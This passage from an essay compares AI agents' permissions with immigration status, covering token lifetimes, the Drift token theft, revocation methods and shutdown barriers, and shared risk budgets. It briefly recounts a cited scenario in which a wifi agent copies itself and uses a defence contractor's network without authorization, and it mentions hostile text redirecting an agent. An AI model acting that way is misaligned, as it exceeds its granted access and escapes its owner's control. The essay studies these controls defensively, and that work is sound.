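are both true. This evidence supports claims about the agent, and a policy turns the claims into the authority the agent has at that moment. The authority can shrink when evidence stops applying and grow back when new evidence arrives, but it can't exceed the ceiling.

In Shajari's main example, a company has tested a trading agent and authorized it to trade on its own under certain assumptions about prices and liquidity. A severe disruption then makes those assumptions false. The agent, its tools and its credentials are unchanged, but the tests no longer justify its authority. The system might lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade, or allow the agent only to recommend trades.

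An agent's authority can change after an action is approved but before it is carried out, so Shajari gives each version of that authority a number, called an epoch. Suppose the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. While the order waits, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still submit the order. In Shajari's design, a program checks the epoch just before the trade and rejects the order, which then needs fresh approval under epoch 42. The number changes only when the agent's authority changes, so routine market news doesn't block queued orders.

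A purchasing agent could have the same problem. Suppose the university tested its procurement agent on a catalogue that lists prices per box, and the supplier switches to cartons of ten boxes. The agent, the manager and the token have not changed, but the tests no longer show that the agent can order the right amount. A continuous check could send every order to the manager until the agent passes new tests. An hourly token would allow orders until it expired, and would then probably be renewed.

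This works only if someone has recorded that the test results depend on how the catalogue lists prices. Similarly, in the student system, DHS can act on enrolment because schools report it, but it gets no report on whether a student still intends to go home. Shajari accepts that a written requirement protects no one if the system can't observe or enforce it, and that many social and ethical requirements are of this kind.

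The evidence for the design is also thin so far. Shajari tested it on trading scenarios with a simulated broker, where it reduced and restored authority as intended and stopped outdated orders. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not that a real company would choose the right evidence or notice in time when it stopped applying. Shajari acknowledges that continuous authorization is an old idea in computer security. The new part is the explicit link between an agent's authority and the evidence that supports it.

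Dates and conditions also fail in different ways. If a monitoring system breaks down, it may report no problems, and the agent will keep its permission unless a lack of reports counts as a failure. A permission with an end date expires even if nobody is monitoring the agent. But the date will also stop an agent that is behaving perfectly, perhaps in the middle of an order, and it does nothing about a misbehaving agent until then.

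A designer can combine the two by issuing short permissions and renewing each one only after checking that its conditions still hold. If the check fails or the monitor stops reporting, the permission expires. The affiliation visas for genetic data roughly follow this design. The designer still has to decide how short the permissions should be.

### An hour or ninety days

Suppose a token lasts for a time *L* and a thief steals it at a random moment during its life. The thief is equally likely to get it at the start, when it has almost all of *L* left, as at the end, when it has almost nothing. On average it stays usable for

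*L* / 2.

If 1,000 agents each hold one token, and each renews when its token expires, the system handles

1,000 / *L*

renewals per unit of time. The table applies both formulas to four lifetimes.

| Token lifetime | Average time a stolen token stays usable | Renewals per day for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 24,000 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | about 143 |
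| 90 days | 45 days | about 11 |

Halving a token's lifetime halves the time a thief can use it and doubles the number of renewals. Shortening the lifetime from 90 days to one hour cuts the thief's time by a factor of 2,160 and increases renewals by the same factor.

An ordinary server can easily handle 24,000 renewals a day, or one every 3.6 seconds. But if a person had to approve each renewal and took ten seconds over it, hourly tokens for a thousand agents would need about 67 hours of approvals a day, which makes human approval of every renewal impractical. With 90-day tokens, the approvals would take less than two minutes a day.

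The average also assumes that nobody notices the theft. Suppose the owner discovers it after a time *d*, shorter than *L*, and can cancel the token immediately (which is often harder than it sounds). The average time the thief has is then

*d* − *d*² / (2*L*).

For a 90-day token and a theft discovered after ten days, this gives the thief about 9.4 days instead of 45. With good detection, cutting the lifetime from 90 days to 30 makes little difference, since the thief would still have about 8.3 days, but cutting it to one hour makes a very large difference. A short lifetime protects most when it is shorter than the time an organisation takes to notice a theft.

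Thirty minutes can still be enough time to do serious damage. A program can copy a customer database in a few minutes, and the procurement agent could place dozens of orders. Thieves also don't steal tokens at random moments. One who finds tokens in old logs will mostly get expired ones, while one who watches a server can take each token as soon as it arrives. Halving a token's lifetime therefore won't reliably halve the damage.

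The calculation no longer holds if the thief also takes the means of renewal. Suppose the procurement agent's access tokens last an hour and the refresh token that renews them lasts 90 days. A thief who steals only an access token can use it for 30 minutes on average, but one who steals the refresh token can keep collecting new access tokens for 45 days on average, as if the hourly limit didn't exist. If the refresh token never expires, the thief can continue until somebody cancels it.

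An authorization server can defend against a stolen refresh token by replacing the token each time the client uses it and accepting each one only once. If the thief uses the token first, the server will reject it when the real agent tries it, and can then cancel the whole series. But if the lab has stopped running the real agent, the server will never receive a used token, and the thief can keep renewing. Tying the refresh token to a cryptographic key also helps, unless the thief controls the machine that holds the key.

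Continuously checking the conditions may not help much here. The manager still works at the university, the account is in good order and the tests still apply, so every check passes. The system would have to detect something about the request itself, such as an unfamiliar network or an unusual pattern of purchases.

### When the date has passed

An expired token stops working because the supplier's server checks it with every request. Nobody checks a person's authorised stay this way. When it ends, nothing happens at the hotel or the workplace, and the person may not meet an official for years. The expiry doesn't make them leave, but it changes what officials can legally do to them later.

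Most visitors leave on time. The DHS overstay report for the year to September 2023 covered about 39 million expected departures by visitors who had arrived by air or sea, and recorded 565,155 overstays, or 1.45%. In 510,363 of these cases the department had no record that the person had left by the end of the period, and in the other 54,792 the person had left late. The rate doesn't measure the effect of the date alone, because visitors also have other reasons to leave, including jobs and families at home and the wish to come back.

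The figures depend on matching each arrival with a departure. If someone flies to Texas and goes home by road through Mexico, there may be no record of the exit, and the person can be counted as an overstayer along with people who never left.

The EU's new Entry/Exit System has the same weakness, although its designers built it to catch overstays. It compares entries with exits and automatically lists people whose permitted days have run out with no exit on record. If an officer or a machine fails to register someone leaving, the system keeps counting days after they have left and eventually lists them. The EU made such gaps more likely at first by letting countries phase the system in over six months from October 2025, registering only some travellers. Guards might record a traveller's entry at one airport but not their exit at another. Travellers can correct the record with other evidence,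 such as a ticket or proof that they were elsewhere, but they may not learn that they need to until their next trip.

An expiry date on an agent's permission needs no exit record, because an expired token is useless wherever the agent has gone. But this holds only if a server checks each request, and only for actions that still require a request. If the agent has already downloaded the price list or handed work to another program, the token's expiry undoes neither.

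It also holds only if the permission really expires. In August 2025 thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts so that it could read and update the customer records stored there. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the tokens for these connections.

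Google's threat intelligence team reported that the thieves used the tokens from about 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, which they then searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Google counted more than 700 possibly affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Salesloft later found that somebody had access to its code repository between March and June, and then reached the cloud environment where Drift kept its customers' tokens.

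As far as the published accounts show, the chat agent didn't malfunction, misread an instruction or exceed its task. The thieves presented valid tokens, and Salesforce's servers accepted them. An expiry date would have helped the customers only if it had come before the thieves finished. The theft went on for ten days, so either the tokens lasted much longer than an hour or the thieves could renew them. Salesforce lets administrators choose whether a connected application's refresh token expires, and one option keeps it valid until somebody cancels it.

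That option creates a standing permission, which lasts until someone removes it, even if nobody is using it. A company that tried Drift for a month in 2023 and forgot about it could still have had a working connection two years later. An official can identify an overstayer by the end date that has passed, but a forgotten connection has no end date to check.

The stolen records also contained passwords and keys, some of which customers had pasted into support requests. Many such keys work for years. A company whose Drift connection was cut on 20 August could still be exposed through a cloud key that an employee had sent to a help desk the previous winter. Shortening the lifetimes of agents' tokens would not make those keys expire any sooner.

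### When renewal costs too much

Research on migration suggests one reason why organisations may keep so many long permissions even if short ones are much safer. In *Why Border Enforcement Backfired*, Massey, Durand and Pren (2016) studied Mexicans who entered the United States without permission. Many had come for seasonal work and gone home afterwards, sometimes year after year. From the mid-1980s the American government spent far more on guarding the border, and each crossing became more expensive and dangerous.

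Migrants kept coming, but those who had got in became less willing to leave, because coming back would mean paying and risking their lives again. Many settled and brought their families. Between 1986 and 2008, the number of Border Patrol officers grew fivefold and funding twentyfold, while the undocumented population rose from 3 million to 12 million. Demand for labour and events in Mexico also affected these numbers, so the two trends alone are weak evidence. The fall in trips home is better evidence that border enforcement helped to keep migrants in the country, because it is what one would expect if people were avoiding a second crossing.

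A permission that is costly to renew might have a similar effect. People who expect trouble getting access back will hold on to it when they don't need it, or will ask for a longer permission in the first place. The logic is easy to put in numbers. Let *c* be the cost of one renewal, λ the expected number of thefts per day for each agent, and *h* the harm done on each day that a thief can use a token. If nobody notices thefts, the average daily cost per agent is

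*c* / *L* + λ*hL* / 2.

The first part is the cost of renewals, which falls as the lifetime gets longer. The second is the expected harm from theft, which rises. The total is lowest when

*L* = √(2*c* / λ*h*).

Suppose a thief steals an agent's token once every ten years on average and does £200 of harm a day. If each renewal takes £1 of somebody's time, the best lifetime for the token is about six days. If a slower approval process raises that cost to £4, the best lifetime doubles to about twelve days. If software renews the token for a hundredth of a penny, the best lifetime falls to about an hour and a half. These figures are invented, but the best lifetime rises with the square root of the renewal cost, so making renewal four times as expensive will lead even a careful organisation to choose permissions that last twice as long.

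Real organisations will probably choose even longer terms, because the person who has to renew a permission often isn't the person a theft would hurt. The employee who connected Drift to a company's records would have had to deal with an expired connection, but the people whose details were in those records had no say in how long it lasted.

In the 1970s, foreign students in the United States had to renew their permission to stay every year, which burdened the immigration service as well as the students. The service responded by abolishing the fixed end date, though it hadn't concluded that students had become more trustworthy. Two years later it complained about weak control and bad records. The same could happen at a university that requires a committee to approve every AI agent's access each month. After a few months of late approvals and stalled orders, somebody will propose making approvals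 annual or indefinite.

Website certificates are some evidence in the other direction. These are digital documents that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site, and for years many administrators renewed them by hand. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate companies agree on the rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Such short lifetimes are practical because software can now renew the certificates. This suggests that people object more to the work of renewal than to expiry itself, so organisations can use short permissions if they make renewal easy.

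None of this evidence measures what people do with agents. A direct test would compare similar teams in one company, some with automatic renewal and others with a form to fill in, and count how many unused permissions each had after a year. The analogy with migrants is also limited because the stakes are so different. A migrant who misjudges the border can die, while a lapsed token delays a lab's order of pipette tips. Still, small annoyances are enough to change how people use software. Some users, for example, already switch off permission prompts to avoid answering them.

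If the authorization server issues a new token every hour without checking anything, the agent has a standing permission in practice. That permission will continue after the manager has left and the project has closed. The expiry still limits how long a thief can use one stolen token, but it no longer makes anyone reconsider whether the agent should have access.

The token and the approval behind it can have different lifetimes, though. The lab's agent could renew hourly tokens automatically, as long as software confirms each time that the manager still has buying rights and the budget still has money. The manager's approval could last for an academic year and then end unless she renews it. For a thousand agents, that would mean about three human decisions a day. Each review would take longer than ten seconds, but the reviewer could notice things the hourly check would miss, such as that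 the agent hasn't bought anything since March.

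## What does it take to withdraw a permission already in use?

A reviewer can let an agent's approval lapse at the end of the year if the agent has bought nothing since March. But if it is buying the wrong things, someone has to end its permission immediately, perhaps while an order is on its way to the supplier. Immigration officials face a similar task when they withdraw permission from someone already living in the country. In 2025 the United States did this to thousands of foreign students and mixed up the steps.

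### Visa, status and removal

Under American law, revoking a student's visa does not end her status, which depends on her studies and conduct. In *Doe v. Noem*, a federal court in Virginia confirmed that losing a student visa is not a failure to maintain status under the regulations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which runs the student database SEVIS, had advised in 2010 that a revoked visa was not in itself a reason to terminate a student's record.

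A revocation also does not by itself remove the student from the country. A revocation that takes effect immediately gives the government a ground for a removal proceeding. The State Department can instead make the revocation take effect only when she leaves, which gives the government no such ground.

In mid-March 2025, Homeland Security compared about 1.3 million student visa records with the National Crime Information Center, a police database. According to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, the search produced about 16,000 matches. Officials discarded about three in five as false, leaving about 6,400. Even a correct match did not necessarily mean that the student was a criminal, because the database also covers dismissed charges, crime victims and missing persons.

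Homeland Security passed the matches to the State Department, which revoked about 3,000 visas. The State Department sent back two lists, one of the revoked visas and one of visas that had already expired, and told Homeland Security to terminate the SEVIS records of everyone on both. Including the expired visas was especially odd, since a student whose visa has expired can lawfully stay and finish a degree.

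The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 18 March 2026 cites a government witness who estimated that officials terminated about 5,500 records between January and early May 2025. They had terminated about six in all of 2024. Press reports, such as one in Reason, put the 2025 figure at about 4,700. Many students learned of the terminations from their universities, which found this explanation in the database: "Individual identified in criminal records check and/or has had their VISA revoked." Students could not tell from this which reason applied to them, and neither necessarily affects a student's status.

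The student in that case, Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, had finished a master's degree in Texas and was doing authorised practical training. Police had arrested her for shoplifting in 2023, and the case was dismissed after she took a course and did community service. ICE terminated her record on 4 April 2025. The State Department revoked her visa shortly afterwards, so the revocation can't have been the reason for the termination. The arrest couldn't lawfully have been the reason either, because the regulations count only convictions for serious violent crime.

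The government argued that ending a SEVIS record does not end a student's status, which generally only an immigration judge or USCIS can do. In theory, the law intends this separation. But the judge pointed out that SEVIS is the definitive record of student status under the State Department's own manual. On its website, Homeland Security told students with terminated records to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately, and warned that they would lose permission to work. The judge found the termination arbitrary and barred ICE from ending Bushireddy's record for any reason outside the statute and regulations. A different judge also ruled in a student's favour in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) of 9 July.

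Universities and employers had acted on the records at once. *Preliminary Injunction Order* (Hayden, 2025) describes six current and former Rutgers students who lost their records in early April. One lost a job as a software developer, and another lost a research post that paid $40,000 a year. The South Dakota School of Mines told Priya Saxena that she could not graduate from her doctoral programme, according to *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the District of South Dakota, 2025). She graduated on 10 May, after the court ordered the government to restore her record.

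### What came back and what didn't

Students, universities and advocacy groups filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in at least 23 states issued emergency orders, according to TIME's *Trump Abruptly Walks Back Student Visa Cancellations. Here's What We Know*. On 25 April, government lawyers announced that ICE would reverse the terminations, Har and Brumback (2025) reported in *ICE is reversing termination of legal status for international students around US*.

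ICE set the records back to "active" and backdated the change so that they showed no gap. It couldn't erase the terminations from the history because nobody can delete past events in SEVIS. The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked. Students like Bushireddy therefore had valid status but no visa. They could stay in the country, but if they left, they would need a new visa from the State Department to return, and no court would review a refusal.

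Backdating a record also doesn't restore three weeks of lost research. A federal judge in California found that the disruption to students' education and work could not be undone, and issued an order on 22 May 2025 protecting students nationwide, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. The government appealed, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended parts of the order that August. In November the appeals court sent the case back so that the judge could modify the order.

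ICE had meanwhile changed its policy. Since 26 April 2025, it has allowed officials to terminate a record because the State Department has revoked the visa with immediate effect, provided they first confirm the revocation. AIP notes that the plaintiffs in one case argue ICE can't make such a change without a formal rulemaking. The dispute could affect many people, since the State Department revoked about 8,000 student visas in 2025.

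The required confirmation is an improvement, but the policy links two decisions that the 2010 guidance kept separate. A student could again lose both the visa and the record because of a bad match in a police database.

### Four ways to cancel an agent's access

Universities and employers reacted to a changed record within days, but a computer system may keep accepting an agent's permission after somebody has cancelled it, because nobody has updated that system. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without some way to revoke its authority, because published incidents have made harm from agents foreseeable. However, "revoke" can refer to several different operations.

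Suppose the university decides at 10:20 to stop its procurement agent, whose token expires at 11:00. The most direct method is to revoke the token, using a standard OAuth request that makes the authorization server stop treating it as valid. If the supplier's server checks each token with the authorization server, it will refuse the agent's next order. But if the token is a signed text and the supplier checks only the signature, the agent can keep ordering until 11:00.

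The authorization server could instead publish a revocation list, which other servers download at intervals. If it publishes a new list every ten minutes and the supplier fetches a copy every five, the supplier might accept the token for up to 15 more minutes. With one bit for each token, a list that covers a million tokens takes up only 125 kilobytes.

A third method is to send connected services a signal as soon as something changes, such as the closing of the manager's account. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has published a common format for these signals. They usually arrive within seconds, though Microsoft says its own version can take up to 15 minutes. Each service must be registered to receive the signals and programmed to respond to them.

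The university can also have the agent's requests refused at an enforcement point, such as its own gateway, or the supplier's server if that server checks the agent's current standing with every request. The refusal takes effect with the next request, whatever the token contains.

| Method | When the supplier stops accepting orders | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | At the next request if the supplier looks tokens up, otherwise at 11:00 | Other tokens that the agent holds or has passed on |
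| Publish a revocation list | By 10:35 | Servers that don't fetch the list |
| Signal connected services | Usually within seconds, sometimes minutes | Services that are offline or never signed up |
| Refuse at an enforcement point | At the next request | Requests that take another route |

Each method except the gateway depends on communication between organisations, so somebody must decide what happens when that communication fails. If the supplier accepts tokens whenever it can't reach the authorization server, a thief who blocks the connection can keep buying. If it refuses them, a fault at the authorization server stops every customer's orders. Accepting a recently checked token for a few more minutes is probably fine for an order of pipette tips, but the supplier should refuse it for controlled chemicals.

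None of these methods recovers what the agent has already taken or sent. When Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens in August 2025, the thieves lost their access but kept the customer records. Work that another company has already accepted is harder to notice than a stolen file, because it may not have had an effect yet.

### An order that outlives its token

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six common frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, an action already under way could still take effect after the framework reported the job cancelled. The problem is worse when the work has moved to another company's computers.

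In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026), Zhu and Wang give a counterexample to the usual idea of a successful shutdown. An agent working for one principal makes a reservation with an outside company and puts a message in a queue for a remote program to read later. The agent's operator then cancels the job and receives a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the agent's process end. All three reports are true, but the queue accepted the message before the cancellation, so the remote program can still read it and turn the reservation into a purchase.

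None of the three steps withdraws all of the agent's authority. The cancellation shows only that a system received the request or tried to carry it out. Ending the process stopped one program on one computer. The revoked token no longer works, but the remote program has its own credentials and doesn't need it.

In the lab's case, suppose the agent reserves ten boxes of tips at 13:50 and leaves a message telling the supplier's fulfilment program to place the final order at 18:00, when a discount begins. At 14:00 the university finds that the agent has been buying the wrong tips and shuts it down. At 18:00 the fulfilment program reads the message, places the order and bills the lab.

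### A cut-off, a barrier and an account of messages

Zhu and Wang's remedy begins with the source of the agent's authority, which they call a root. Here the root is the lab manager's approval. A permanent ledger numbers each version of the approval, much as Shajari's system numbers the changes in a trading agent's authority.

First, the university records a cut-off. In one step, the ledger retires the current version, say version 7, and fixes a list of every system and channel the agent's work could have reached. It also fixes a list of messages already sent under version 7. After the cut-off, nobody can use version 7 to issue a new token or pass authority to another agent. Work already approved doesn't stop, because the supplier may not have heard about the cut-off yet.

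So every place where an effect can occur needs a barrier. Once the supplier's ordering system learns of the cut-off, it refuses any order that relies on version 7, including orders already queued. If it accepted an order between the cut-off and the barrier, it must issue a receipt that identifies the order, the approval behind it and the order's place in the log relative to the barrier. The supplier uses its own log to determine whether the order or the barrier came first, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the university's.

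| Time | Ordinary shutdown | With a cut-off and a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | The agent reserves tips and queues the order | The same |
| 14:00 | The university cancels the job, revokes the token and ends the process | The university also retires version 7 of the approval |
| 14:01 | The supplier confirms an order for gloves that the agent sent at 13:59 | The same |
| 14:02 | Nothing | The supplier starts to refuse version 7, blocks the queued order and issues a receipt for the gloves |
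| 18:00 | The supplier orders the tips and bills the lab | The supplier orders nothing |

The procedure doesn't reverse anything, so the university still has to pay for the gloves or return them. But it learns about them at 14:02 instead of when the invoice arrives.

The third part of the remedy accounts for messages in transit. Suppose the supplier finds its outgoing queue empty and reports that it has finished. A moment later it sends the courier a delivery request. Just before the request arrives, the courier checks its incoming queue, finds nothing and also reports that it has finished. Both reports were correct when they were made, but a van will still collect the parcel.

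To prevent this, each message has a unique identifier, and both ends record it. Let *F* be the set of messages on the university's fixed list, *S* the set that senders report having sent, and *R* the set for which receivers report a final outcome. The university needs

*S* = *F* = *R*.

The receiver can accept the message into work it is tracking, refuse it at a barrier, or let it expire under an enforced deadline. Comparing the total number of messages with the total number of these outcomes wouldn't be enough, because if senders report five messages and receivers report five outcomes, one of those outcomes could belong to some other message.

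### Three verdicts

Each company then signs a report about its own systems, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** nothing on the university's list can produce a new effect under version 7, and the verifier has a receipt for everything the companies accepted before their barriers.
- **Not quiescent:** the verifier has found something specific that is still live, such as a queued order or an unanswered message.
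- **Indeterminate:** the verifier has found no live work, but evidence is missing or contradictory.

An indeterminate verdict never becomes positive just because time has passed or the agent reports that it has stopped. Ordinary software often treats silence as success, so this rule is probably the design's most useful idea for organisations that never adopt the rest. If the courier doesn't reply, the university should record that it doesn't know whether a delivery is coming, and perhaps phone to check.

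Zhu and Wang also show why some cases have to stay indeterminate. If the courier's system offers no way to query a booking, block it or confirm its outcome, a system with a live booking can look exactly like one without, and further analysis can't tell them apart.

The researchers tested the design with a program on a single machine, using a separate process as the remote worker and harmless log entries as the "effects". The program matched the expected outcome in all 17 scenarios. Seven of these tested late effects, which were blocked only when the barrier was in place. The late effect went through in both scenarios with cancellation alone and in the one with a cut-off but no barrier. With both a cut-off and a barrier, the barrier blocked it in all four scenarios, including one after a restart and one against a process that had loaded its information before the cut-off. A separately written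 checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

These results show that the design works as specified. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves and connected no outside service, so the tests can't show whether a real supplier or courier would implement the design correctly. They work for a company, Accentrust, but they make no claim beyond the test program.

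The guarantee rests on nine assumptions. Some are ordinary, such as that nobody can forge a signature and that the ledger survives a crash. The guarantee also requires that the fixed list is complete and that every listed system enforces its barrier. If a listed system can't provide evidence, the verdict is indeterminate. An unlisted route is more dangerous, because the verifier can return "quiescent" while a forgotten scheduled job is waiting to place an order. Two further assumptions are needed only for the process to finish, roughly that every company eventually replies and that every message eventually reaches an outcome. If a company never replies, the university may never get a positive verdict.

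The full procedure would be excessive for most purchases. The supplier could get much of the benefit by having its fulfilment program check, just before placing an order, whether the approval for it is still in force. At 18:00 the program would find that the university had withdrawn its approval, and would drop the order. The university wouldn't have a certificate covering every company involved, but it doesn't need one for £180 of pipette tips. A bank shutting down an agent that moves money through several other institutions might need one.

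### Work that somebody else has also approved

A cautious administrator who deletes everything that came from the agent, including helper agents, queued messages and bookings, can still miss messages that have already moved to another company, and can stop work that should continue.

Suppose the lab and a teaching department share a weekly delivery of dry ice. Both managers have approved it, and either approval is enough. The supplier's records show that the lab's agent set up the delivery. If the university deletes everything that came from that agent, the teaching department loses its dry ice because of a problem it had nothing to do with.

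Leaving the delivery alone isn't right either, because it would continue under an approval the university has cancelled. It might also charge the lab's account and rely on the lab's higher spending limit. Zhu and Wang compare this to laundering, since the cancelled authority stays in effect by passing through something shared.

Their solution is to record, for each piece of work, every smallest set of approvals that would be enough to justify it. Call these sets *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, and let *a* be the approval that the university has cancelled. The work may continue only if there is some set *Wᵢ* for which

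*a* ∉ *Wᵢ* and every approval in *Wᵢ* is still in force.

For the dry ice, the sets are {lab} and {teaching department}, so the delivery can continue without the lab's approval. If a purchase needs both managers to agree, the only set is {lab, teaching department}, so cancelling either approval ends the purchase.

The delivery can continue under the teaching department's approval only if somebody switches it to that approval in a single recorded step, after checking that the approval is current and without making the delivery any larger. A program that handles both departments' orders can then keep running, but it can no longer use the lab's authority.

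Immigration law makes a similar distinction for families. A student's husband who enters as her dependant normally loses his status if she loses hers. If he has since changed to his own status as a worker, her loss doesn't affect it, but he must have applied for that change and officials must have approved it.

### Time to finish

Countries often give people time to leave after their permission to stay ends, and how much time depends on why it ended. In the United States, foreign students get 60 days after completing a degree, and many skilled workers who lose their jobs get up to 60 days. People who broke the rules get little or no time, and students who fail to maintain their status get no grace period.

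A grace period also allows less than the permission it replaces. A student can use the 60 days to pack up a flat and say goodbye, but not to keep working. When the State Department revoked the visa of Saxena, who had lived in South Dakota for at least five years, it warned her by email that deportation can happen too quickly for people to secure their belongings or settle their affairs.

Unlike a visa holder, an agent has no home to pack up, so any grace period is for the people who depend on its work. Suppose the procurement agent is replacing one enzyme supplier with another. It has cancelled the old order and is about to place the new one when the university shuts it down. The shutdown works as intended, but it leaves the lab without enzyme for Monday's experiment. Stopping the agent five minutes earlier or later would have avoided this.

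To avoid this, the university could give the agent a temporary permission that covers only what it has already started. For the next half hour, the agent could place the replacement order, cancel a reservation or give the manager a list of open orders, but it couldn't search for new products or start another purchase. The enforcement point would apply these limits, since a misbehaving agent can't be relied on to follow them.

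Whether to allow this depends mainly on the likelihood that the agent is doing harm. Let *p* be that probability, *h* the harm a bad agent would do per hour, *w* the hours needed to finish and *s* the cost of stopping at once. Orderly wind-down is the better choice when

*phw* < *s*.

Suppose an agent needs half an hour to finish its task, and stopping it abruptly would spoil £150 of materials. If it were compromised, it could waste £2,000 an hour. When the university is shutting the agent down because its manager is retiring, the chance that it is compromised might be one in a thousand. The expected damage from letting it finish is £1, so it should finish. If somebody has reported a stolen token and the chance is 90%, the expected damage is £900, and the university should stop the agent immediately. In this example, the two choices have the same expected cost when the probability is 15%.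 Few revocations are likely to fall near that point, because the person ordering one usually knows whether it is routine or an emergency.

Even in an emergency, someone else can finish the work. The university could cut off the agent at once and have the manager, or a simple program with its own narrow permission, place the enzyme order. Zhu and Wang likewise treat any attempt to repair or reverse completed actions as a separate job that needs its own approval. Handing over the work takes longer, and the manager may not know what the agent had left unfinished, so the agent's records need to be good enough for someone else to take over.

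An immediate stop does the most harm when the decision to revoke was a mistake. If the supplier holds the queued order for an hour instead of deleting it, the university can release the order if it finds the alarm was false. ICE changed the students' records without any such pause or a chance for them to respond. In Bushireddy's case even a short check would have been enough, because the spreadsheet ICE relied on showed that the charge against her had been "DISMISSED".

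## Where do agents differ from people in ways that break the model?

When ICE terminated Bushireddy's record, it acted against one person living in one country. She was the same person the consulate had assessed, and losing her status threatened plans she cared about. Those who write border law can assume all of this about every permit holder, but any of it can be false of an AI agent.

### One permit, fifty holders

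A permit is designed for one holder in one place. A consulate that issues a student visa knows it will only ever cover one person. But anyone who can run an agent can usually run many copies of it at once.

Suppose a cloud that stores genetic data lets a researcher's agent read 100 donors' records an hour, so that a mistake or a theft exposes only a few people. The researcher is in a hurry and starts 50 copies. Each copy keeps to its limit, and together they read

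50 × 100 = 5,000

records an hour. The cloud set the limit for one agent, but the researcher decides how many agents there are, so in effect she sets the total. To keep control of it, the cloud has to count what all her agents read and stop them together at 100. The lab's £2,000 monthly spending limit already works this way, because it counts what the lab has spent, whichever agent placed the orders.

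The agents don't have to be identical copies. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 procurement agents. Each agent bought for one product line and could place orders of up to $50,000, while the company could tolerate $250,000 of risk a day. The agents normally stayed well within that amount. When a supplier's prices jumped, it made sense for every agent to buy immediately. The check on each order approved every purchase, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, taking on 2.4 times the tolerable risk on average. With ten agents, the same checks kept the company within its limit, but with a thousand, the total reached 48 times the limit.

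The remedy is one account for each owner, which a program outside the agents checks before every purchase. Let *R* be the risk the company has already taken on or reserved, *c* the risk that the new purchase adds, and *B* the budget. The purchase goes through only if

*R* + *c* ≤ *B*.

The charge *c* is a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund or cancellation, so it is small for a draft order and large for a signed long-term contract. In the simulation, this kept every run within the limit. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the per-order checks let all of it through, but the shared account let through only $459,000. An emergency brake that stopped purchases once losses reached the limit did worse, because the agents had already made their purchases by then.

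During the rush, the shared account let through only 14% of the purchases, and the company would probably have wanted some of those it blocked. The account also depends on accurate charges. If somebody labels a final sale as refundable, or many purchases go wrong together when the charges assume they won't, the real loss can exceed the budget.

A shared limit works only if the host can tell which agents belong to the same person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this link "thin" identity and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. Without it, the researcher could open 50 accounts under 50 names and get her 5,000 records despite the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar trick with reputations, where one agent registers many identities that vouch for one another. It proposes allowing each person at most one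 root credential and visibly binding every agent to a person, so that others can disregard 50 recommendations that come from the same source.

Telling agents apart, which Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity, is much harder. In their opening story, a homeowner lets an AI agent improve the wifi. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without authorization. By the time investigators arrive, some agents no longer exist, and it isn't clear whether the rest count as one agent or dozens. A copy may inherit all or part of an agent's memory. An operator can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original remains.

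A host can limit quantities without settling this. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues compare an agent to a car in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*. After a collision, the victim wants to know who was driving, not the other car's identification number. An agent that lasts for seconds can't be held responsible, so what matters is who gave it the task or supplied the model. The cloud provider only needs to know that all fifty copies belong to the researcher.

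Counting holders also fails to limit competition for work. A cap on work permits limits how much work foreigners do, because each person can do only so much. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a market in which one agent can hold several jobs at once. The more jobs each agent could hold, the more of the market went to those with the best reputations. Inequality was also lower with more types of work. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one participant has nearly everything, was 0.70 with one type of work and 0.24 with 64. To spread the work around, a platform would have to cap the jobs per owner or vary the work, since a cap on the number of agents would do little.

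### Changing after the check

Border officials assume that the person they admit is the one the consulate assessed, and a fingerprint can confirm that person's identity. People change during a stay, but nobody can replace a visa holder's judgment overnight. An agent's name and credentials can stay the same while its operator replaces the model, instructions or tools that determined how it behaved in tests.

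*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for changes in what an agent can do while its model and code look the same. For example, the lab might connect its procurement agent to email so that it can chase late deliveries. The supplier sees the same agent, but hostile text could now get it to send the lab's correspondence to strangers. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool's provider can also expand what an agent can do by changing the tool's description, without anyone at the lab installing anything. Shajari describes newer agents that revise their own instructions, skills and memory as they work. He would not assume that an agent's earlier permission still holds after such a change.

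A full review after every change would be unworkable, since an agent with a memory changes with every conversation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a better method, in which the document that certifies an agent lists in advance the changes that void it. These include a new area of work, actions with more serious consequences, the loss of an important safeguard, new access, new routes for delegation, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. Surapani and colleagues add new instructions, changed tools and tampering with the agent's memory to the list.

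| What has changed | What the lab does before the agent acts again |
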